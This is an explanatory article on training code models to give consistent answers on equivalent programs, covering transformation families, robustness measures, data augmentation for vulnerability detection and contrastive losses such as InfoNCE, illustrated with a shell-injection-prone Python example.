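# Training code models to treat equivalent programs alike: augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training

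## Equivalent programs, and how a model's robustness to them is measured

Code models are neural networks that read or write computer programs. They flag security holes, find duplicated code and complete half-written functions. They learn these tasks from program text, but the same behaviour can be written in many ways, with different variable names, kinds of loop or orderings of lines that do not depend on each other. A code model's answer often changes with these choices, even though the program still does the same thing. Since about 2020, researchers have been developing training methods meant to prevent this, mostly by rewriting programs automatically and using the rewritten copies in training.

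A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behaviour, and the resulting program is a variant of the original. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) requires that, on every possible input, the two programs return the same value or raise the same exception, and have the same externally visible effects; if one halts, so must the other. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs meet that standard, so in practice researchers rely on rewrite rules with stated conditions, and on tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations wherever possible in three Python projects, ran about 43,000 tests, and found that no test's outcome changed. They note that this is not a proof, because tests cover only part of what a program can do.

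### One function and three variants

The Python function below pings each machine in a list. It has a security hole because it inserts each host name unchecked into a shell command. If a host name contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the shell will run that command too.

```python
# original
def ping_all(hosts):
    for i in range(len(hosts)):
        os.system("ping -c 1 " + hosts[i])

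# renaming
def ping_all(v0):
    for v1 in range(len(v0)):
        os.system("ping -c 1 " + v0[v1])

# for-loop to while-loop
def ping_all(hosts):
    i = 0
    while i < len(hosts):
        os.system("ping -c 1 " + hosts[i])
        i = i + 1

# dead code
def ping_all(hosts):
    if False:
        print("all hosts down")
    for i in range(len(hosts)):
        os.system("ping -c 1 " + hosts[i])
```

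(The renaming is safe as long as callers pass the list by position and not by the parameter's name.)

In clone detection, where the model decides whether two programs do the same job, any two of these four should count as a match. In vulnerability detection, the model should flag all four. In code completion, the correct output depends on the variant. Suppose the model receives each function up to and including the loop header and has to write the rest. The original and the dead-code variant need the `os.system` line with `hosts[i]`. The renamed variant needs `v0[v1]` instead, since `hosts` no longer exists there. The while-loop variant also needs the line `i = i + 1`, without which the function pings the first machine forever.

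Models have failed to treat programs alike even after much simpler changes. In *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) changed the loop in one copy of a Java function and the variable names in another, then had a small model summarise all three versions. The summaries ranged from "create the table names for the given table" to "create the types of the types". Much stronger systems still have some of this weakness. Mahmud and colleagues tested coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B on real software issues, before and after rewriting the surrounding code. Most of the drops in performance were small, with the largest at 6.7 percentage points, but 6 of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark showed a statistically significant drop.

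### Transformation families

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of code-model robustness and counted 121 distinct transformations. The table follows its grouping.

| Family | Example | Share of the 45 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `count` becomes `var1` | 86.5% |
| Dead code | insert `if (false) {...}` | 64.5% |
| Control flow | for-loop becomes while-loop; swap the if and else branches and negate the condition | 58% |
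| Data | `8` becomes `2 * 4` | about half |
| Small rewrites | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b`; reorder independent statements | 36% |
| Functions | move an expression into a function of its own | 24.5% |
| Comments, library calls | delete a comment; swap `printf` for `cout` | under 10% each |

Li and colleagues use a different classification, sorting 27 Java and 24 Python transformations into five groups by how much of the program's syntax tree each one affects. The choice of groups matters because a claim that a model copes with a "new family" of transformations depends on how the families are defined.

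Transformations within a family also vary. Renaming, for example, can use random strings, numbered placeholders or plausible names. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) uses random strings, changing a variable called `sum` to `uoWIfiQc`. In *ReCode*, a robustness benchmark for code generation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) had a second model suggest new names that fit the context. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reports that different ways of carrying out one family of transformation expose different errors in clone detectors, even with the same number of edits in the same places. A robustness figure is therefore specific to the rewrites used to measure it, and "robust to renaming" is vague unless it comes with a description of how the new names were chosen.

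### Encoders, code generators and the stages of training

An encoder turns a whole program into a vector (a list of numbers), which a simple further step then uses. For example, two programs might count as clones if their vectors point in nearly the same direction, or a small classifier might label a program "vulnerable" or "safe" from its vector. A code generator writes code one token at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. A token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word. Coding assistants and agents use code generators.

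*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders remain the practical choice for comparing and sorting code, even though generators are now dominant. A developer might use an encoder to remove near-duplicates from a training set or rank search results. Encoders such as CodeBERT have about 125 million parameters, and the paper cites evidence that they can match or beat generators of 7 to 15 billion parameters on such tasks at a much lower running cost. Much of the work on robustness training concerns encoders.

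Training happens in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of unlabelled code. An encoder typically learns to restore hidden tokens (He and colleagues hide 15% of them), while a generator learns to predict the next one. Continued pretraining gives a pretrained model more training of a similar kind, on new data or with an extra objective. Fine-tuning adapts the model to one task using examples with known answers, such as functions that experts have marked vulnerable or safe. Developers can apply robustness methods at any stage, but they have to repeat changes to fine-tuning for each task, whereas a single change to pretraining serves all later tasks.

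### Invariance and equivariance

Write $x$ for a program, $T$ for a transformation and $f$ for a model. The model is invariant to $T$ if, for every program to which $T$ applies,

$$f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

*Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bug detector, which should reach the same verdict on `x=2; y=4` and `y=4; x=2`. The paper also reports how often models broke this rule when predicting a function's name, using reorderings as slight as a swap of two statements. Code Llama's prediction changed in 18% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%.

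A detector that labels every program "safe" satisfies the invariance equation but is useless, so invariance is only worth having together with accuracy.

For code completion the equation asks for the wrong thing, as the `v0[v1]` case shows. There the output should change in step with the input. With $q$ for the generator,

$$q(T(x)) = M_T(q(x)),$$

where $M_T$ is whatever change $T$ calls for in the output. This is equivariance. If $T$ renames `hosts` to `v0`, then $M_T$ makes the same replacement in the completion. If $T$ turns the for-loop into a while-loop, $M_T$ adds the line `i = i + 1`. If $T$ inserts dead code above the loop, $M_T$ does nothing, and the equation reduces to invariance.

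Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built a hard test of this by putting a line such as `len, print = print, len` before a Python function. The line swaps the names of two built-in functions, so the correct way to print the length of `x` becomes `len(print(x))`. For 1,000 functions from GitHub, they compared the probability each model gave to the correct body with the probability it gave to the ordinary body, which the swap had made wrong. Every model in this comparison, including GPT-3 and Codex, favoured the wrong body. Chat models instead had to choose between the two versions. GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude models of that period did so 10 to 18% of the time.

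That test is unnatural and those models are long out of date, but newer models still depend on names. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) compares models' accuracy on programs with their original names and with the names rewritten. Of the models tested, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the largest share of their original accuracy, but that was only 64% and 62%.

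Testers usually run the completed function against unit tests rather than compare completions token by token. A correct completion should pass whether the model was given the original program or a variant, so testers can check for an invariant pass-or-fail result instead of equivariant text. This works well for measurement but leaves open how to train a generator for equivariance.

### The measures

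Standard accuracy is the share of original test programs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the same measure on transformed programs, and it depends a good deal on who picks the transformation.

A random-transformation test averages the model's results over randomly drawn variants of a program, while a worst-case test counts a program as correct only if the model handles every variant correctly. Wang and colleagues approximate the worst case by drawing several random variants of each prompt and requiring a correct answer on all of them. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) went further by searching for the most damaging variants. Their adversary tries sequences of transformations and chooses the inserted names using the model's gradients, which show how the error responds to each change in the input.

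The difference between random and searched-for changes can be large. A small 2020 network that predicted the names of Java methods had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 37.8. Randomly chosen dead code lowered that score by 4.0 points, and dead code found by search lowered it by 7.7. Wrapping code in a redundant try/catch block lowered it by 2.5 points at random and by 9.4 after a search. Mahmud and colleagues sampled changes without a search, so they describe their figures as lower bounds on the harm.

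Two ratios build on these accuracies. The relative drop is the part of standard accuracy that the transformation destroys:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{standard accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{standard accuracy}}.$$

Wang and colleagues call this measure Robust Drop. It is called Drop% in *CodeFort* (2024) and Relative Degradation in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026). Robust Drop and Drop% use worst-case accuracy, so their figures are not directly comparable with those based on average accuracy.

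The share of the drop recovered concerns a training method and compares the model before and after treatment:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy after} - \text{robust accuracy before}}{\text{standard accuracy before} - \text{robust accuracy before}}.$$

A hypothetical vulnerability detector is tested on 100 programs and five random variants of each. The baseline model correctly classifies 80 of the original programs and 70% of the variants. It classifies all five variants correctly for 50 programs. Two training methods, A and B, each produce a new model.

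| | Untreated | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Robust accuracy, random | 70% | 76% | 77% |
| Robust accuracy, worst of five | 50% | 62% | 55% |
| Relative drop, random | 12.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Relative drop, worst of five | 37.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Share recovered, random | – | 60% | 70% |
| Share recovered, worst of five | – | 40% | 17% |

Method B has multiplied every accuracy by 1.1. It has made a better detector that is exactly as sensitive to rewriting as the old one, and the gap between originals and random variants has even widened, from 10 points to 11. Yet its robust accuracy on random variants rises by 7 points against Method A's 6, and on those variants it "recovers" more of the drop. Anyone who reported only that row would conclude that B is the better robustness method. (For a user who simply wants right answers on oddly written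 code, B is in fact slightly the better buy, provided no attacker is choosing the variants. It just hasn't made the model more robust.)

Neither ratio means much unless standard accuracy is reported with it. A model that scores 68% on everything has no relative drop, but it does worse than the untreated detector on both the original programs and the random variants.

Average accuracy also hides changes on individual programs. Suppose that, on one random variant of each program, the untreated detector loses 14 programs it had right and gains 4 it had wrong. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but 18 verdicts have changed between right and wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore count changes in both directions as a separate measure. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of models that write formal checks for hardware designs,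 tracks correct-to-wrong changes separately, because an overall gain can hide the loss of correct answers.

Results for agents are also noisy, because the same agent can solve an issue on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the unmodified code and once on each of 20 variants before attributing any difference to the rewriting.

### Four approaches to the problem

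The most direct approach is data augmentation, which adds variants of programs to the training set with the same labels so that the model learns from examples that the differences don't matter. It needs no new architecture or training objective. Pei and colleagues object that there are far too many possible rewrites and combinations of them to enumerate, and that a model can still fail to be invariant to a rewrite that was in its training data.

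Contrastive learning acts directly on the vectors, pulling the representations of equivalent programs together and pushing those of unrelated programs apart. He and colleagues point out that the transformations supply the matched pairs, so nobody has to label the code or write descriptions of it. The approach suits encoders, but it is less clear what it should do for a generator whose output has to follow the variable names.

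Proponents of adversarial training think that random variants are too easy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues replace the usual training loss on a program with the loss on the worst variant that a search can find. They reason that a model that handles the worst variant should also handle milder ones. An obvious concern is how much compute it takes to run a search inside the training loop.

The last group of methods removes the variation instead of training against it. The survey *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes two such methods: replacing every variable name with a placeholder for "unknown", and rewriting all programs into one standard form before the model receives them. The placeholder guarantees that renaming variables cannot affect the model, but it also discards any information in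 the names. Other methods change the model's architecture. Pei and colleagues designed a network that provably ignores harmless reorderings of statements, and *Names Don't Matter* (2026) proves that, for its architecture, renaming interchangeable symbols in the input renames the output to match and changes nothing else. Such guarantees are stronger than anything training can provide, but each covers only the transformations its designers anticipated.

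## Training on transformed copies

Deciding whether a C function has a security hole takes an expert, and the popular public datasets contain only around 10,000 vulnerable samples, according to *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2024). Once an expert has marked `ping_all` as vulnerable, its renamed, while-loop and dead-code variants are vulnerable too, so nobody has to review them. Qi and colleagues' rewriting tool produced about 28 new functions a second on one workstation.

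The main advantage of data augmentation is that it produces new labeled examples without anyone having to label them. It is also convenient because it changes only the training examples, so it works with existing training code and any model that a developer can fine-tune.

There is also good reason to expect training on transformed copies to help. Suppose most of the vulnerable functions in a training set come from one project whose programmers preferred while-loops. A model can then lower its training error by treating while-loops as a sign of vulnerability. If the training set also has copies of those functions with for-loops, still labelled vulnerable, this shortcut reduces the error less.

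### The augmented loss

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training programs, $y_i$ their labels and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average penalty:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Adding $k_i$ variants of program $x_i$, made by transformations $T_{i1}, \dots, T_{ik_i}$, gives

$$L_{\text{add}}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\ell\big(f(T_{ij}(x_i)), y_i\big)\Big], \qquad N = n + \sum_i k_i.$$

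The shared label $y_i$ is the only thing in this formula that tells the model the programs are equivalent. No term compares the model's answer on a program with its answer on the variant. (For a code generator, the target often has to change along with the program.)

The other option is to put a variant in place of each original:

$$L_{\text{replace}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(T_i(x_i)), y_i\big),$$

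where the training code draws $T_i$ at random, usually afresh on each pass through the data, and sometimes draws "no change". Replacement keeps the training set the same size, so a pass costs no more than before. Its drawback is that the model sees less code as people actually wrote it. Adding copies keeps all the real code but lengthens training, and it can also shift weight between programs without anyone intending it. A long function with 40 places to rewrite yields at least 40 variants, and in $L_{\text{add}}$ it then counts for 41 times as much as a short function with none. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding*, a different team from the one behind *ReCode*, ran into this imbalance and dealt with it by drawing the same number of variants for every program.

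### Building a variant from the syntax tree

A rewriting tool first parses the program into a syntax tree, in which a loop is one node with its header and body as branches. It searches the tree for nodes that fit a rule, such as "any for-loop", and checks the rule's preconditions at each one. If they hold, it replaces the node and converts the tree back to text. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) made a separate variant for every eligible place in a Java method, producing 2.8 million variants of the test methods in three datasets. Qi and colleagues also applied several rules to the same function, and 89% of their variants came from combining rules this way.

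The preconditions are the hard part. Here is a version of `ping_all` that skips blank names, followed by a careless for-to-while rewrite:

```python
# original
def ping_all(hosts):
    for i in range(len(hosts)):
        if hosts[i] == "":
            continue
        os.system("ping -c 1 " + hosts[i])

# careless rewrite
def ping_all(hosts):
    i = 0
    while i < len(hosts):
        if hosts[i] == "":
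            continue
        os.system("ping -c 1 " + hosts[i])
        i = i + 1
```

In the for-loop, `continue` moves on to the next value of `i`. In the while-loop, it jumps back to the test and skips the line that increases `i`, so the function hangs at the first blank name. To avoid this, a tool can either leave such loops alone or copy `i = i + 1` in front of every `continue` that belongs to this loop and not to a loop nested inside it. Even then, the rewrite is safe only if the body never assigns to `i` or changes the length of `hosts`, and if no later code reads `i`, which ends one higher after the while-loop than after the for-loop.

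Changing `x += e` to `x = x + e` is generally safe for Python numbers and strings, but it can change a program's behavior if `x` is a list. With a list, `x += e` extends the existing object, so the new items also appear in every other variable that refers to it, whereas `x = x + e` builds a new list and leaves the old one unchanged. A function that used `+=` to add a host to its caller's list would stop doing so after the change. The syntax tree doesn't record whether `x` is a list, so the tool has to work out the type or leave the statement alone.

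The same rule can go wrong in C for a different reason. One of Qi and colleagues' worked examples turns `cnt -= 1` into `cnt = cnt - 1` inside the loop condition `cnt -= 1 >= 0`. C parses the original condition as `cnt -= (1 >= 0)`, which subtracts one. A plain text replacement gives `cnt = cnt - 1 >= 0`, which C parses as `cnt = ((cnt - 1) >= 0)`, so the counter would get stuck at 1 instead of counting down. A tool that works from the syntax tree can find where the operand ends and put brackets around it.

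Some conditions depend on code that the tool may not have. *Source Code Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, points out that the context of a piece of code can span several functions or files, so a local edit can change what a program does elsewhere. Yu, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Data Augmentation by Program Transformation*, presented SPAT, a tool with 18 rewrite rules for Java that accepts snippets without the code they depend on. Two of its rules, as described in the documentation of SecurityLab-UCD's modified copy of *SPAT*, are not strictly safe. One swaps neighbouring statements that share no variables, but swapping two such print statements can change the order of the output. The other turns `"123".equals(x)` into `x.equals("123")`, which throws an exception instead of returning false when `x` is null.

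### Checking the variants, and what the errors do to labels

Most researchers check a sample of variants by eye. Qi and colleagues read 200 of theirs and found no mistakes. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) refined nine Java rewrites over several rounds of trial and error. *Auto-SPT* (2025) automates the check. It searches for combinations of rewrites and returns a variant only if an equivalence checker has accepted it.

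Published transformations can fail badly on new code. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 papers with 94 different transformations. They took 39 from the four papers that shared code for several C or C++ transformations, and applied them to Devign, a dataset of 27,318 functions labelled vulnerable or not. They read up to 20 results for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 changed what a function did. One moved the declaration of a loop counter into the header of the first loop that used it, so a later loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. A renaming rule from another tool did not account for assembly code inside C functions.

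Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation after a single bad result, and the rules had originally been used on other datasets, sometimes on whole files, so the 59% figure doesn't mean that 59% of the variants in earlier training sets were wrong. The 16 transformations that passed may still be unsound, because one that fails on 10% of functions has about a 12% chance of passing a check of 20. A tool with a 1% error rate would pass Qi and colleagues' check of 200 about 13% of the time, and at that rate more than 32,000 of the 3.2 million functions they generated would be wrong.

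How much an error matters depends on the task. The version of `ping_all` that hangs still has its shell-injection hole, so the label "vulnerable" remains correct. But labeling it a clone of the original is wrong, and trains a clone detector to ignore the difference that makes one program hang. The worst case is when a faulty rule adds a bug to a sound function, because the broken copy is still labeled "safe" in the training set. Unlike random noise, these errors are easy to learn, because a faulty rule produces the same bug with the same wrong label every time it is applied to the same pattern.

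Some breakage may be harmless. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) cites earlier work in which augmentation improved models despite the risk of broken syntax. That is plausible for a missing bracket, because the code is only input to the model and is never run, but the result is much less reassuring about false labels.

### A curriculum, and variants at test time

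SPAT's documentation links to models from the same period for naming Java methods, writing comments and detecting clones. Wang and colleagues used nine of SPAT's rules for Java and ten rewrites they chose themselves for C and C++. They fine-tuned three encoders from 2019 and 2020, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa had been pretrained only on ordinary English text.

They added two things to plain augmentation. The first is a curriculum, meaning that training goes from easy examples to hard ones. For clone detection and code search, the model starts on original programs and gradually meets more variants. For a third task, finding student programs that solve the same problem, it starts with the problems that models find easiest. The order made a real difference there even without any variants. CodeBERT scored 82.8 with examples in random order, 85.3 from easy to hard and 78.7 from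 hard to easy. (The measure is mean average precision, which is higher when the correct programs come nearer the top of the list.)

The second addition is test-time augmentation. The model processes each test program and three variants of it, and the final answer combines the results. This needs no retraining, but each prediction takes about four times as much computation, and Wang and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply to code generation.

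With everything switched on, CodeBERT rose from 82.8 to 92.9 on same-problem retrieval. RoBERTa reached 86.6 and so overtook ordinary CodeBERT, which had the benefit of pretraining on code. The gains on the other tasks were smaller. Wang and colleagues also removed one component at a time, with these results on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task, model and measure | Untreated | Full method | No training copies | No test-time variants | No curriculum |
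|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-problem retrieval, CodeBERT (mean average precision) | 82.8 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 87.2 | 91.5 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT (F1) | 96.4 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| Code search, GraphCodeBERT (mean reciprocal rank) | 69.6 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 70.8 |

(In the last two rows, removing the copies removes the curriculum too, since the curriculum consists of phasing them in. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the first correct result.)

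The training copies account for only about 2 of the 10 points gained on retrieval. In code search, adding copies without the curriculum did very slightly worse than using test-time variants alone. Clone detection is the one task where the copies produced nearly all of the gain, but that gain was under a point. The benchmark was BigCloneBench, and *Pathways to Leverage Transcompiler based Data Augmentation for Cross-Language Clone Detection* (2023) reports that SPAT's makers drew their rules from clone pairs in BigCloneBench and one other dataset. The rules may therefore suit that benchmark unusually well.

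Training on more kinds of variant did not always improve results. With the amount of training data held fixed, leaving out the control-flow rewrites raised CodeBERT's retrieval score from 92.9 to 93.4.

Test-time variants don't always help. Hort and colleagues tried them on vulnerability detection, using their 16 surviving transformations and two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on Devign. The better model, VulBERTa, scored 64.7% on the original functions. A majority vote over the variants lowered its score to about 51%, below the roughly 54% it would get by calling every function safe. The two models' predictions changed on 49% of the variants, about as often as unrelated guesses would, so the vote mostly added noise. Averaging works when a model is right on most variants and errs on different ones each time, a condition these models didn't meet.

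### Augmenting vulnerability data

Qi and colleagues used only rewrites they thought real programmers would produce. Their seven rules split compound expressions, split compound assignments, negate an if-statement's condition and swap its branches, divide or merge if-statements, flip comparisons, and convert loops in either direction. They applied the rules to Big-Vul, a collection of 188,636 C and C++ functions, of which 10,900 are vulnerable.

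Fine-tuning used only a small part of the 3.2 million variants, enough to increase the vulnerable training functions from 7,631 to 22,893, with an equal number of safe ones. The test set stayed in its original form. The table shows the version with both classes augmented.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Recall, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 66.8 → 75.5 | 48.0 → 71.9 | 59.1 → 74.6 |
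| GraphCodeBERT | 63.2 → 73.3 | 33.8 → 66.7 | 47.8 → 71.4 |
| UniXcoder | 74.7 → 75.1 | 66.6 → 67.1 | 72.4 → 72.9 |
| PDBERT | 73.7 → 73.8 | 63.5 → 61.3 | 70.7 → 70.1 |

The two weaker models improved a great deal, while the two stronger ones hardly improved. Qi and colleagues suggest that the stronger models, UniXcoder and PDBERT, had already learned about program structure in pretraining, so training on rewrites of that structure added little. Alternatively, the weaker models may only have needed more training. Their gains came largely from recall, the share of vulnerable functions that they caught. GraphCodeBERT missed two thirds of these functions when trained without transformed copies, and tripling the number of training examples may have fixed much of that regardless of what the examples looked like.

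One comparison counts against this second reading. On a different split of the data, Qi and colleagues tripled GraphCodeBERT's training set with material from two other sources. Its accuracy started at 59.1%, fell to 58.7% with a dataset of mostly synthetic examples, and rose to 60.6% with functions into which a tool called VGX had injected vulnerabilities. Their own variants raised it to 67.2%. So a larger training set was not enough by itself to produce a gain of that size. But the other two datasets differ from the test code in ways that variants of Big-Vul functions do not, and this may have limited the model's accuracy.

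Large language models can now do the rewriting, so nobody has to program each rule. Ouchebara and Dupont used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to enlarge a dataset of 576 vulnerable functions in nine classes. In one condition, the model refactored existing functions using at least two of 18 listed techniques. In another, it wrote new vulnerable functions after seeing examples. They then trained CodeBERT to tell the classes apart. Its average F1 over the classes was 0.62 on the original data, 0.64 with generated functions, 0.65 with refactored ones and 0.67 with both.

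The difference between 0.64 and 0.65 is too small to show whether refactoring is better, and the combined set had twice as much new data as either set alone. Refactoring took 58.5 seconds per function, compared with 13.4 for generation, and was far slower than a rule-based tool. Only 84.5% of the refactored functions parsed, while all of the generated ones did.

A bigger worry is whether the labels are correct. Ouchebara and Dupont asked GPT-5.1 Thinking to confirm the vulnerability in a sample of the generated functions, and it confirmed none. It also confirmed none for most classes in the original, hand-checked data, so the result is weak evidence either way. They didn't run this check on the refactored functions because, they argued, refactoring preserves the label by design. But the permitted techniques included adding safety guards, and a guard in the right place fixes the vulnerability.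 The prompt told the model to keep the vulnerability, but it may not have always done so.

### Invariance, or just more data?

Augmented training sets are larger than the originals and often better balanced between classes. Either change can improve a detector without making it less sensitive to rewriting. The obvious control is random oversampling, which adds exact copies of rare-class examples until the classes are equal. Because the copies show the detector no new ways of writing the same program, any improvement they produce has nothing to do with invariance.

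*A Study on Mixup-Inspired Augmentation Methods for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Daneshvar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong a control oversampling can be. LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, had an F1 of 34.7 when trained on Big-Vul with its natural imbalance of about 16 safe functions to each vulnerable one. Oversampling the vulnerable functions raised the F1 to 38.5, a relative gain of 10.82%. The best augmentation method raised it to 38.1, a gain of 9.67%.

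Those methods altered the vectors inside the model rather than the program text, so the study doesn't show that rewritten programs are no better than repeats. The best method set some of the numbers in a vector to zero at random, and true mixing, which takes a weighted average of two programs' vectors, reached only 37.1. The study does show that a method can improve on the untreated model by nearly 10% and still gain less than simply duplicating examples. Daneshvar and colleagues also mention that their own earlier method, in which large language models write new vulnerable code, outperformed oversampling at a higher cost.

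To isolate the effect of rewriting, an experimenter would train one model on repeated copies of the original programs and another on rewritten variants, keeping the number of examples, class balance and number of training steps the same. Any advantage of the second model would then come from the variants. Testing both models on original and rewritten programs would show whether the second is more invariant or just more accurate overall. Wang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Ouchebara and Dupont all omitted the comparison with repeated copies, and none reported robust accuracy.

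Training on rewritten copies improved CodeBERT's score in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but their figures indirectly suggest that it did not make the model much less sensitive to how a program was written. Combining answers over several variants of a program at test time can help only if the model treats the variants differently. On same-problem retrieval with the curriculum in place, this raised CodeBERT's score from 85.3 to 90.8 when it had trained on originals alone, and from 87.2 to 92.9 when it had trained on variants as well. The second gain is no smaller than the first, even though the test variants came from the same rewrites as the training copies.

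## Pulling the representations of equivalent programs together

Data augmentation only trains a model to give a program and its variants the same label, so their vectors can stay far apart. An encoder trained on augmented data might put the for-loop version of `ping_all` in one region of its vector space and the while-loop version in another, while the classifier on top learns to label both regions "vulnerable". This works on the training set, but a new variant that falls between the two regions could get either label, and a clone detector that compares vectors directly would treat the two versions as unrelated.

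Contrastive learning penalises the distance itself, and it can do so in pretraining, before anyone has chosen a task. (Fine-tuning then changes the encoder again and may undo some of this.)

Ordinary pretraining gives an encoder a reason to represent equivalent programs differently. To restore a hidden variable name, it has to keep track of `hosts` in the original program and `v0` in the renamed copy. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT depend on names in *ContraBERT*. They used POJ-104, a collection of C and C++ solutions to 104 programming exercises, and kept only the programs that each encoder matched correctly without fine-tuning. After they renamed up to eight variables per program, accuracy on these programs fell from 100% to about 40%.

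An encoder that gives every program the same vector is perfectly invariant, so it would trivially minimize a loss that only rewarded closeness. Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* that pushing away the vectors of unrelated programs, called negatives, rules out this solution.

### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive methods for code use the InfoNCE loss from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It trains the encoder to pick out a variant of a given program, called the anchor, from a list in which all the other candidates are different programs.

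Let $s_j$ be the cosine similarity between the anchor's vector and candidate $j$'s, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Exponentiating the similarities and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}.$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. The usual penalty for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Writing $+$ for the positive, this gives

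$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log p_+ = -\log\frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}.$$

Suppose the anchor is `ping_all`, the positive is its renamed version with a similarity of 0.8, and two other candidates have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing these similarities by a temperature of 0.1 and exponentiating gives $e^8 \approx 2981$, $e^6 \approx 403$ and $e^2 \approx 7$. The positive's share of the probability is 2981 out of 3392, or 88%, so the loss is $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$.

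The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is $p_j/\tau$, which is 1.19 for the candidate at 0.6 and 0.02 for the one at 0.2. Training therefore pushes the more similar negative away from the anchor much harder than the other. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) derives this effect for losses of this type. At a temperature of 0.1, the derivative for the closer negative is 55 times as large as for the farther one, but at a temperature of 1 it would be only 1.5 times as large.

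### When a negative is really another variant

Suppose the candidate at 0.6 is the while-loop version of `ping_all`. InfoNCE allows only one positive, so it treats this version as a negative. Since this version is also the most similar negative, it gets nearly all of the push, and the encoder learns to separate two programs that do the same thing.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning*, which dealt with labelled images, has a loss that allows several positives. If $P$ is the set of positives for an anchor,

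$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} \log p_j.$$

The probabilities in the example stay the same. The renamed version contributes 0.13 and the while-loop version contributes $-\log 0.119 \approx 2.13$, for an average of 1.13. This average can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.13, because two positives must share the probability. The lowest possible average is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when each gets half.

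The derivative for a positive is now $(p_j - \tfrac{1}{2})/\tau$. It is −3.8 for the while-loop version, so training pulls that version strongly closer. It is +3.8 for the renamed version, whose $p_j$ is above $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so training moves that version away until the two are equally close.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm also matters. Averaging the two probabilities first would give a loss of 0.695, almost exactly the minimum, because the two variants together already have 99.8% of the probability. The loss would then hardly pull the more distant variant closer. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* compared both forms on image classification, and averaging after the logarithm did significantly better.

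### Making pairs and finding negatives

Jain and colleagues' method, ContraCode, makes its variants with Babel and Terser, two tools that JavaScript developers use to convert and shrink code. It has 11 transformations, among them reformatting, renaming, inserting or removing dead code and working out constant expressions in advance. Ten of them preserve behaviour. The eleventh deletes lines at random, to stop the pairs from being too easy to match. For each of 1.8 million methods, Jain and colleagues applied random subsets of the transformations up to 20 times, and 89% of the methods ended up with more than one distinct version. (CLAWSAT, a later method, instead searches for variants that the model finds difficult.)

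A longer list of negatives makes the test harder, but encoding thousands of programs at every step takes a lot of memory. ContraCode therefore stores the vectors of earlier programs in a queue of more than 100,000. The encoder changes during training, so old vectors would soon stop being comparable with new ones. To limit this, a second copy of the encoder produces the stored vectors, and its weights follow the first copy's slowly. In *CoCoSoDa*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate that one 80-gigabyte graphics processor can handle up to 199 negatives per step without a queue and over 4,000 with one.

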